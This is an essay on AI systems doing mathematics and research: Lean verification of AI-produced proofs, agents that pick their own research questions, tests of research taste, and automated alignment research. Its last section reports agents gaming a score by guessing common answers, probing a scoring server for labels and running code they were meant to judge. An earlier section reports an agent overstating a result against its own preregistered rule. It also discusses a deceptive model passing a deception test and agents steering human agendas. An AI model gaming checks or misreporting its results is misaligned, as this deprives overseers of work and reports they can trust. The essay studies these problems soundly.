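Leaving out the condition on zero is a fairly safe mistake, because nobody will manage to prove the result. Typing "<" instead of ">" is worse, because the theorem then has a trivial proof. An AI system looking for any proof would probably find it at once, and the kernel would correctly accept it. This is specification gaming again, with the flaw in the theorem's statement instead of a scoring program.

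Definitions can cause the same trouble. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. The Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no value at *s* = 1, but Mathlib's definition gives it one that nobody chose. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of this function, apart from the well-understood "trivial" ones, has real part 1/2. If the value at 1 had been zero, the hypothesis would have been false in Lean for a reason unrelated to primes. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts how Buzzard and a colleague noticed this danger. Two other mathematicians proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes *s* = 1 anyway.

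The obvious way to check a statement is to read it along with every definition it depends on. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

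He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement of the theorem is right is that the system proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a definition had described one of the entries incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a proof would not reveal a definition that let too many groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

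A simpler problem is that the code may not state the paper's main result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Buzzard found this problem in about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code. One paper claims to settle a conjecture about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees the paper next to its Lean file could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

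### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof consisted of a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document.

The Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the result by the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release: whether the formal statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether several checkers accept the proof.

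The first of these questions is usually the hardest, but here people had already answered it. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Computers did most of the remaining work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the compilation of all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. One independent checker finished checking the whole proof in 28 minutes.

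An AI system also helped to build and run the tests of its own work. Sutherland ran his tests with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Claude had written con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the proof. Relying on those tests alone would have been a serious weakness, but the official kernel and several checkers from other developers also accepted the proof, and dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines.

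Sutherland also tested the meaning of the statement by connecting it to simpler ones. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about divisors. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all the numbers that divide *n*, and let γ be a constant of about 0.577. Then, for every *n* above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln(ln n)

This version uses neither the zeta function nor complex numbers, so an error in Mathlib's definition of either could not change its meaning. Someone who distrusts those definitions can read the inequality instead.

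### Yang–Mills and a theorem that was too weak

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry forces, such as the gluons that hold quarks together. For decades they had no proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved this for the pure theory, which contains the force carriers but no matter. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) notes that this is only half of the Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

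OpenAI gave the material to outside experts to verify the proof, explain it, check how it credited earlier work and decide how to publish it. The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the five-member physics committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so he helped judge whether the proof met an objective he had helped specify.

The committee had a computer-checked proof but no ready-made statement to compare it with. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. Meanwhile the proof stayed private. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported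 that mathematicians were pressing for its release and that the 1,147 written pages would have to wait until after the Lean version.

By 25 November the committee had finished checking the first submission. Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The proof could therefore have been valid and still have shown the existence of a different theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

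It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. No proof checker could have detected this, because a formal proof does not record where its ideas came from. Credit helps people find related work and the experts who can judge a new claim.

The check took at most 30 days, compared with about a day for the Riemann hypothesis. Much of the difference probably comes from the work of stating each problem in Lean. Alpöge's proof could use a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, while the committee had to work out what would count as a Yang–Mills theory. The Riemann proof was also public from the start, so dozens of people could work on it at once.

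The committee thought its findings justified holding such material for a short, fixed period. But it decided that the group applying such a policy should not set it. It therefore released everything it still had, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about.

A similar dispute had followed an earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), critics disputed the credit for the proof and questioned whether the formal statement captured the informal claim. The proof also addressed an easier problem than the Millennium Prize version, which has no outside force.

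### Who chose the problems

In smaller projects it is usually clear who decided what. For *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026), Akiyama picked the problem and gave AI models the objective, and the models did the mathematical research and formalization. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), people chose the targets and definitions, and AI agents wrote all the Lean code. AI reviewers then looked for overclaims, and the team corrected or narrowed the statements the reviewers flagged.

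OpenAI's October release was much larger. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified when released. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". It added that an advisory group had asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. The Yang–Mills committee likewise said it had not expected or asked for OpenAI's claim.

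Mathematicians had posed many of these problems long before, so OpenAI did not take over inventing the questions. But it decided which ones to attempt and when, which also affected what other people worked on. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of three hours of model time per result on average. Five senior physicists spent weeks on one submission. When proofs arrive this quickly, whoever chooses the problems also strongly influences how experts spend their time, even if those experts fully control verification.

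### Verified and understood

A computer can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. The best-known precedent is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite set of arrangements and used a computer to check them all, which nobody could have done by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof brought an empirical element into mathematics. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof checker Coq accepted. This removed most doubts about the computation but still did not provide a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

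Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). A verified finding has passed an accepted check. An understood finding is one that people can also explain, defend and contest. Heidari and Mohseni also want the scientific community to keep the skills it needs to work without depending on a particular AI system.

By this standard, the Riemann hypothesis was verified on 21 November but not yet understood. It was a harder case than the four-colour theorem because Appel and Haken had designed that proof's strategy themselves and left the long list of cases to the computer, whereas Alpöge credited Claude with a decisive choice in the argument.

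People quickly began to close this gap. Within five days of the release, a rewritten proof was available in a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original. One 265-page guide for human readers reduced the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but did not prove them. Three days after the certification, mathematicians proposed a collaborative project to write a readable proof.

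AI can help with this work. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In the October 2026 post "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. According to a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, most or all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts, but Claude produced a better-written version of this proof on request. A clearer text makes the argument easier to understand, but people still have to learn it before they can use or question it.

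### Whether control requires understanding

Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society can correct its mistakes only if it understands the science it relies on. Without that understanding, it "gradually cedes control to the systems it relies on". This would be true, they say, even if AI were more accurate than human scientists. Good results in familiar areas would not guarantee good results in new ones, or show that the AI was pursuing human aims. Checking either would require people who could judge independently.

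The opposing view, which Heidari and Mohseni attribute to the philosopher Ortmann, is that people can rely on AI once they have established that it is reliable. Scientists already depend on instruments and statistical software that few of them could fully explain, and doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can use such treatments while the search for an explanation continues, as long as the record labels them "verified but not yet understood". They also concede that explaining results that already work takes time away from finding new ones.

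Proof checking is probably the best case for the reliability view, because the check does not depend on the AI that produced the proof. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as one step in another argument can now use it without knowing why it is true. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Proofs and Prompts post, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them. That is a high standard for knowledge, but for control it matters more that people can rerun the check and reject a proof that fails.

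People still need to understand the theorem's statement. The Yang–Mills committee could tell that OpenAI's formal theorem was too weak because they knew what makes something a Yang–Mills theory. If nobody had known this, a valid proof of the wrong theorem might have been accepted as a historic result. Keeping control of verification in mathematics therefore depends more on understanding the statements of theorems than every step of their proofs.

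Choosing what to work on next takes a deeper understanding. A mathematician who knows why a method worked can judge where else it might work and which problems are worth trying. Fukui calls the gap between a verified proof and an understood one an "understanding debt", and argues that methods can spread only through minds. This seems too strong now that AI systems can themselves apply a method to new problems. Mathematics could keep advancing without human understanding, but people would find it increasingly hard to judge which direction it should take.

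### Fields without a proof checker

Formal checking can be useful outside pure mathematics when an argument starts from explicit assumptions. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies Lean to the theory of system identification, a branch of engineering that builds mathematical models from measurements. An AI assistant helped write the code, and people checked that the formal statements matched the original results.

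*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* applies the same division of work to everyday scientific questions, such as how fast a cup of coffee cools. An AI agent proposes a model and its assumptions, a person approves or rejects them, and Lean checks the reasoning that follows. Two agents each solved four problems correctly. The person typically had to read about 30 lines out of 300, and never more than 97.

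That is a large saving, but those few lines contain the hardest scientific judgments. In one problem, ten black balls have been drawn from a box of 50, and the agent has to predict the colour of the next ball. It knows the average share of black balls in similar boxes and how much that share varies. Many distributions fit those two numbers but give different predictions, so a person has to decide which is reasonable. Lean can then confirm that the prediction follows from the chosen distribution, but not that the distribution describes real boxes.

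The difficulty is greater when scientists infer a general theory from observations. No amount of data logically proves a theory, so a formal argument has to add assumptions, such as a model of how errors arise. Lean could have confirmed that A-Lab's software found the best match among the structures it considered, but not that those structures included the right one.

A formal argument would at least have put that assumption in writing, where a critic could find it. Formalization helped in this way with a failed proof by Fukui, a psychiatrist, who had argued over 60 pages that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof without identifying an error and suggested formalizing it in Lean. Many of the steps passed Lean's checks, but to complete the argument Fukui had to state one claim separately, and the manuscript contained no proof of it.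 Anyone judging the argument could now start with that claim instead of searching 60 pages for a mistake. In an experimental science, a person would then have to test the missing assumption by experiment.

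## Agents that choose their own research questions

In most automated research, people narrow the question before the machine starts. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that came up with psychological hypotheses, tested 288 people online and wrote three papers. People had given the agents three established topics: visual working memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. All three papers are about how abilities like these relate to one another. Each project cost about $114 to run, while the participants cost about $4,500. The second and third papers reused the first one's data, so they needed no new payment that a person might have questioned.

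Fujimura gave an agent much more freedom. A person described the research area in a sentence or two, and the agent wrote candidate questions, picked one and carried out the study. Fujimura reported every run, so the results show which questions an agent chooses when nobody filters its output.

### How the agent forms a question

One person and four AI agents take part in each run. The person approves the instructions, supplies an access key for paid services and opens a terminal. A management agent starts the work and relays messages without giving research advice. The research agent, which runs on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, forms the question, does the study on a laptop and writes the paper within 12 hours. It consults a critic once, using another OpenAI model. A reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then reruns the study from its records and writes a review. The research agent has two hours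 to respond.

The research agent follows a written procedure to form its question.

1. It writes down the first three questions that come to mind. It may still choose one of them, but none can score more than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and describes what each can do without naming it. It then looks for fields outside computer science where people could not make some judgment because they lacked that ability, and writes at least twelve questions.
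3. It puts each question through six checks. For example, it asks whether the study really needs the new technology, whether the answer simply follows from the definitions, and which decision each possible answer would change.
4. It searches for earlier work on the best five questions, tries out the best three on a small scale and scores every candidate on seven qualities.
5. It sends the best five to the critic without their scores and decides which criticisms to accept. It may not choose or drop a question because of the critic's own ranking or suggestions for new topics.
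6. It chooses the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The agent makes all these judgments itself and records its reasons, but nothing enforces the rules. In one run it kept a question about weather forecasts, although it acknowledged in its notes that someone could have studied the mathematics before 2024.

### Thirteen runs and a few changed sentences

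Fujimura developed the procedure over 13 trial runs, revising the instructions along the way. Only a sentence or two set the research area, but when those sentences changed, the topics usually changed a lot. These six runs show the range of topics.

| Run | Research model | What the instructions said about the area | What the candidates were about | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-6-sol | Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | A classical probability problem |
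| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; "AI-era problems" welcome | AI or tools for AI agents (9 of 16) | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are AI research agents | AI behaviour or research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science, for human researchers and practitioners | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Document retrieval |
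| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | No field; a hint about societal problems and open data | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring of long-lasting chemicals in drinking water |
| 12 | gpt-6.1-sol | The same hint, starting from new technologies | Societal problems (15 of 17) | Forecasts from wastewater testing |

The most informative comparison is between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model and environment. Run 10 was about computer science and produced no candidates on societal problems, while 14 of run 11's 15 candidates were about them. Runs 9 and 10 were both about computer science, and Fujimura counted seven candidates in run 10 that closely matched ones in run 9, although neither run had access to the other.

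These comparisons were not controlled, because the model and other parts of the instructions often changed at the same time. Fujimura also did the classification. The new version for run 11 removed the old field, added the hint and named different readers, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. But a jump from none to 14 of 15 is too large to dismiss as chance.

Some influences on the topics were accidental. In run 10, the instructions limited the agent's storage and computing, and seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The agent seems to have turned its working conditions into research topics. The choice of model may matter too. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced gpt-6.1-sol in run 13, 14 of 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, while the earlier model's candidates had used none, although both models read instructions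 in Japanese. Someone who treats a storage limit or the choice of model as a technical detail may therefore be steering the research without knowing it.

### The five reported runs

Fujimura then translated the instructions into English, ran a pilot and froze the system. The five reported runs produced 77 candidate questions, all on society or the environment. The most common topics were the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12), and the least common were energy (4) and cultural heritage (3). The agent took between 33 and 72 minutes to choose a question.

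The agent often dropped candidate questions because it could not get the data or technology it needed. One promising idea was to test whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, but the agent could not access the software. The five questions it chose were about detecting changes in tree cover, estimating the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together, measuring changes in crop diversity, mapping small wetlands, and matching wetlands with similar water patterns.

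The critic raised 119 points across the five runs, and the agent accepted 89 of them at least in part. None of the points changed which question the agent chose, but they improved the studies. For the crop study, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method on the same computer-classified map, so errors in the map would have gone unnoticed. It switched to farmers' declarations.

The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every draft and found that most of the serious problems were in their interpretation. In the last run, the agent had written a rule in advance for deciding whether satellite data helped to match wetlands. Shuffled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the agent ignored the rule in the draft's abstract and presented the improvement. After the review, the agent wrote that the study had not established an improvement. The reviewer could catch this because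 it had the plans and records as well as the paper. However, it reran the agent's own code, so it could have missed an error in that code.

No human experts have evaluated the papers. Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, with fairly high ratings for correctness and low ratings for novelty and generality. According to 19 of the 20 reviews, readers could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. The agents could finish a study without help, but they were less good at finding questions whose answers people needed.

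Fujimura had planned to count five runs after the pilot but, after seeing the results of three, decided to count the pilot as well and cancelled the last run. The paper reports this change. The change probably did not make the results look better, because the pilot's paper received the lowest average score from the two outside models. Still, five runs with one research model are a small sample.

### Can models recognize a good research direction?

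An agent that chooses its own question has to judge its own ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

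The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and the weakest model got about 41%. The team estimates that experienced researchers would agree with the researcher's preferences 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

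The comparison favours people less than it appears to. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to cases in which one of them was already sure. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, since the models had no such discussion. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Many of their disagreements came from different views about what would work or what was important, so a model that disagrees with a researcher isn't necessarily wrong.

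Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite being instructed not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is much closer to the human score. This is arguably the more relevant figure, because choosing a research direction usually means comparing different questions. With so few pairs, each model's overall score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

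Models do much better when someone has already chosen the problem and the experiments return a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments for one of eight problems in AI development, and a separate coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing each needed to reach the same result. This task is much closer to Battleday and Gershman's easy problem of science, while judging proposals belongs to their hard problem.

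Other tests use later events to decide which ideas were good. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a snapshot of the literature from 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad direction but did much worse on concrete approaches. An earlier project, *TastyBench*, asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest, and found them quite bad at it. Both tests reward agreement with the scientific community. *IdeaTaste* would count a good question that everyone overlooked as a miss, and *TastyBench* says that citations may be a poor measure of research taste.

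### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

A model with average judgment could still do harm if many laboratories used it, because the laboratories would tend to choose the same topics. Bisht and colleagues cite some evidence of narrowing from an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify natural science papers that used AI. They then mapped papers as points in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely samples of papers spread out. The AI papers spread out 4.63% less than the others, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

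The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Individual researchers therefore have good reason to use AI even if their field becomes narrower. But the study is observational, and scientists who adopt AI may already work in areas with plenty of data. The effect on topics is also modest. People chose the questions in nearly all of these papers, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when agents choose them.

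*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model's research ideas with those of experts. More than 100 researchers in language technology took part, and they rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. A follow-up study that Fujimura cites found that the model's advantage disappeared once people carried out the ideas. The original study also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

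Fujimura's agents also repeated themselves across runs, although no run had access to another. All five listed AlphaEarth, a set of satellite data processed by AI, and four based their studies on data of this kind. The first "obvious" question in every run was about heat, and the last two studies used the same inventory of American wetlands.

The model probably caused some of this, but so did the rules. The agent had to use a recent technology whose output was publicly available and check its results against public data. Few resources met all these requirements, so the rules that made the studies easier to verify also narrowed the choice of problems. Five human teams with the same brief might also have converged, but Fujimura had no human teams for comparison.

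### Approving a proposal and choosing one

A laboratory could require a person to approve each question before the agent starts, but a right to reject questions gives less control over problem selection than a right to choose them. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, officials propose a level of public spending, such as a school budget, and voters accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that everyone knows in advance.

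The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose an agent proposes what share of a laboratory's time should go to satellite mapping, and a director has to approve it. The director's ideal share is *v*, and the share if the director refuses is *q*, which is below *v*. A proposal *x* is worse for the director the further it lies from *v* in either direction. The director therefore accepts *x* whenever

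|x − v| ≤ v − q

which means any share from q up to 2v − q. Suppose the ideal is 50% and the fallback is 20%. The highest share the director will accept is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80%. An agent that favours satellite mapping can propose exactly that. The director approves, but 80% is 30 points too high and the fallback was 30 points too low, so the director is no better off than before. A director who could choose freely would have picked 50%.

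The agent has more power when refusing its proposal would lead to a worse outcome. If refusal would leave the share at 40%, the agent can get at most 60%, but it can get 100% if refusal would leave the share at zero. A laboratory whose equipment sits idle until someone approves the next project is therefore in a weak position to refuse.

This result rests on strong assumptions. The options lie along a single line, and the director dislikes a share that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The agent makes one offer and knows the director's preferences and the fallback, and the director accepts when indifferent between the offer and the fallback. An agent unsure of the director's limit would have reason to ask for less. The director must also understand the proposal, because a director who misjudged it might approve something worse than the fallback.

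The agent also needs a consistent preference of its own. A habit of choosing problems with convenient data would be enough, without any hidden plan, although a mild preference would produce a proposal well short of the limit. In practice, a director can also reject a question and ask for another, which Fujimura's agent took about an hour to produce, but this helps only if the next proposal is different.

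Rival proposals can protect the director, but only if the rivals want different things. Suppose a second agent wants as little satellite mapping as possible. If the first agent proposes 80% and the second proposes 25%, the second is five points closer to the director's ideal of 50%, so the first has to moderate its proposal to win. Each has a reason to keep moving closer to the ideal than the other until both propose 50%. Two agents that both favour satellite mapping have no such reason, unless each also cares about having its own proposal chosen. Several copies of one model might therefore offer the director very little real choice.

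Being able to amend proposals also helps the director. If amending takes no effort, the director can change 80% to 50%, and the agent loses its advantage. But if the director minds the work of amending as much as being ten points from the ideal, the agent can still get 60%. Rewriting a research question is much harder than changing a percentage, because the person has to think of a better question.

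Fujimura's system gave the research agent nearly all of this power. The critic saw only five of the candidate topics and could not add others, since the rules barred the agent from choosing a topic on the grounds that the critic had proposed it. That design suited a study of what the agent would choose but would be a poor one for a laboratory that wanted to control its agenda. The people who kept three of The AI Scientist's 161 ideas had more control, although the system had written the whole list. Heidari and Mohseni want people to keep real authority to reject AI proposals and also to set the standards for judging them. Judging by the model, the authority to reject proposals would achieve little if people did not also set the standards.

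### Questions that nobody asked

Some people consider problem selection the worst step to lose control of because no later check can flag a question that nobody asked. For instance, Fujimura's reviewer could show whether a study of wetlands was sound, but its job was to assess that study, not to compare it with everything else the agent could have done.

The discovery of oxygen supports this argument but also shows its limits. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that lead gained weight when heated slowly, although the leading theory held that something left the metal. Battleday and Gershman explain that chemists routinely weighed solids and liquids but not the surrounding air, and that most in continental Europe did not believe air could combine chemically with other substances. Antoine Lavoisier made progress by including air in the problem. A program called STAHLp later "discovered" oxygen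 from two statements, but its programmers had chosen them with the answer in mind, and one already mentioned the gas.

The metal's extra weight was a clue that the theory was missing something, although weighing the metal more carefully would not have shown chemists that they needed to measure the air. A neglected question can therefore show up later as a result that does not fit the theory. Other neglected questions leave no such clue in the research. If nobody studies a disease, no experiment will give an unexpected result, but patients and doctors may still notice the neglect. People outside the research loop can therefore sometimes provide the check that the loop lacks.

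Records can also help. Fujimura's logs contain the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them, so a person can see that the bird-call study was rejected because of access rather than merit. Comparing several runs also showed how often the agents returned to satellites and heat. Neither method can reveal a question that the agent never thought of, but someone who knows the field could read a list of 15 candidates in a few minutes and notice what was missing, which would be much harder if they saw only the winning proposal.

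Setting the broad direction also takes people very little time. In Fujimura's trials, changing a few sentences moved nearly all the candidates to a new area. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before finishing a draft, so a person who disliked the direction could have changed it the next day. Checking results takes much more work, because every study the system produces adds more to check.

Changing direction between projects works less well when projects are long or the answer is needed by a deadline. A study of a drug's side effects is much less useful if it begins after millions of people have taken the drug. People may also take a while to notice that the direction is wrong. Fujimura had to read the agent's candidate topics to notice that it was basing them on its own storage limits, and needed several versions of the instructions to arrive at the final area. A laboratory that approved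 projects one at a time and never reviewed them together could miss such a pattern for years.

People therefore have the strongest reason to keep choosing the broad research area and the questions that have to be answered in time. Letting agents choose the specific question seems much less dangerous when projects are short, people can see the rejected questions, and someone regularly compares what the agents study with what people need.

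## AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when they don't. AI systems now do some of this research. It produces the training methods, tests and monitors that developers use on their next AI systems, which may then carry out the next round of research. A deceptive model could pass a faulty test for deception, and its developers might then use that model to write the next test. A search for battery materials, by contrast, doesn't change the software that runs it, and when A-Lab misidentified a powder, the error affected only the paper that reported it.

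### One number to raise

Anthropic started with a problem that has a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe agents that looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents tried to raise a measure called the performance gap recovered:

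(S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's score, S is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and C is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well after learning from the teacher as after learning from correct answers.

Anthropic reports that nine agents scored 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of research, which cost about $18,000. Two of the company's researchers had scored 0.23 in seven days, according to the news site Claw Times. The agents' success carried over unevenly to other tasks. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, a summary of the experiment, gives scores of 0.94 for mathematics but only 0.47 for code.

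The same summary lists ways agents gamed the score. One guessed the most common answer to mathematics problems, another probed the scoring server for the correct labels, and a third ran the code it was supposed to judge. These tricks can produce right answers without showing how a weak teacher can train a strong student, which was the question people had asked.

### Ten failures that people could already measure

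Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The researchers chose ten widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
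| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage the task doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that contradicts its own knowledge |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Changes its output because of a person's demographic group |
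| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

People also chose the measures. Each failure had three to five benchmarks (sets of test cases with a scoring rule), and the agents tried to raise the scores of small open models on them. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 closed three quarters of the gap.

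The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent could not score well by overfitting one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that leaves even one benchmark no better than before scores zero.

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and a shared leaderboard, then picked a method to try. Before training, it wrote a short paper describing the method, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not change its reasoning to fit the result. One monitor checked the code for rule violations, and another checked that the code matched the paper. Training took about half an hour on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model.

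The agents could choose any training method and build their own data, but they could not copy the behaviour of Claude or another leading model, have a larger model write the data, or use any benchmark data. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's performance in college-level knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

### What held up on unseen tests

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not been shown or told about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

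The most independent test was Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a fully independent test of those methods, but they had not used Petri to choose any. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length. Using a variety of measures seems to have mattered a lot, because agents that optimized a single benchmark got results that did not generalize.

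The team compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

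The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and includes some luck. Anthropic's most striking comparison is for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic puts the advantage of Claude's best method over the best human proposal at 20%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat it as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

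In a second experiment, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. Once the failure and the measures were set, human advice on where to start had no detectable benefit.

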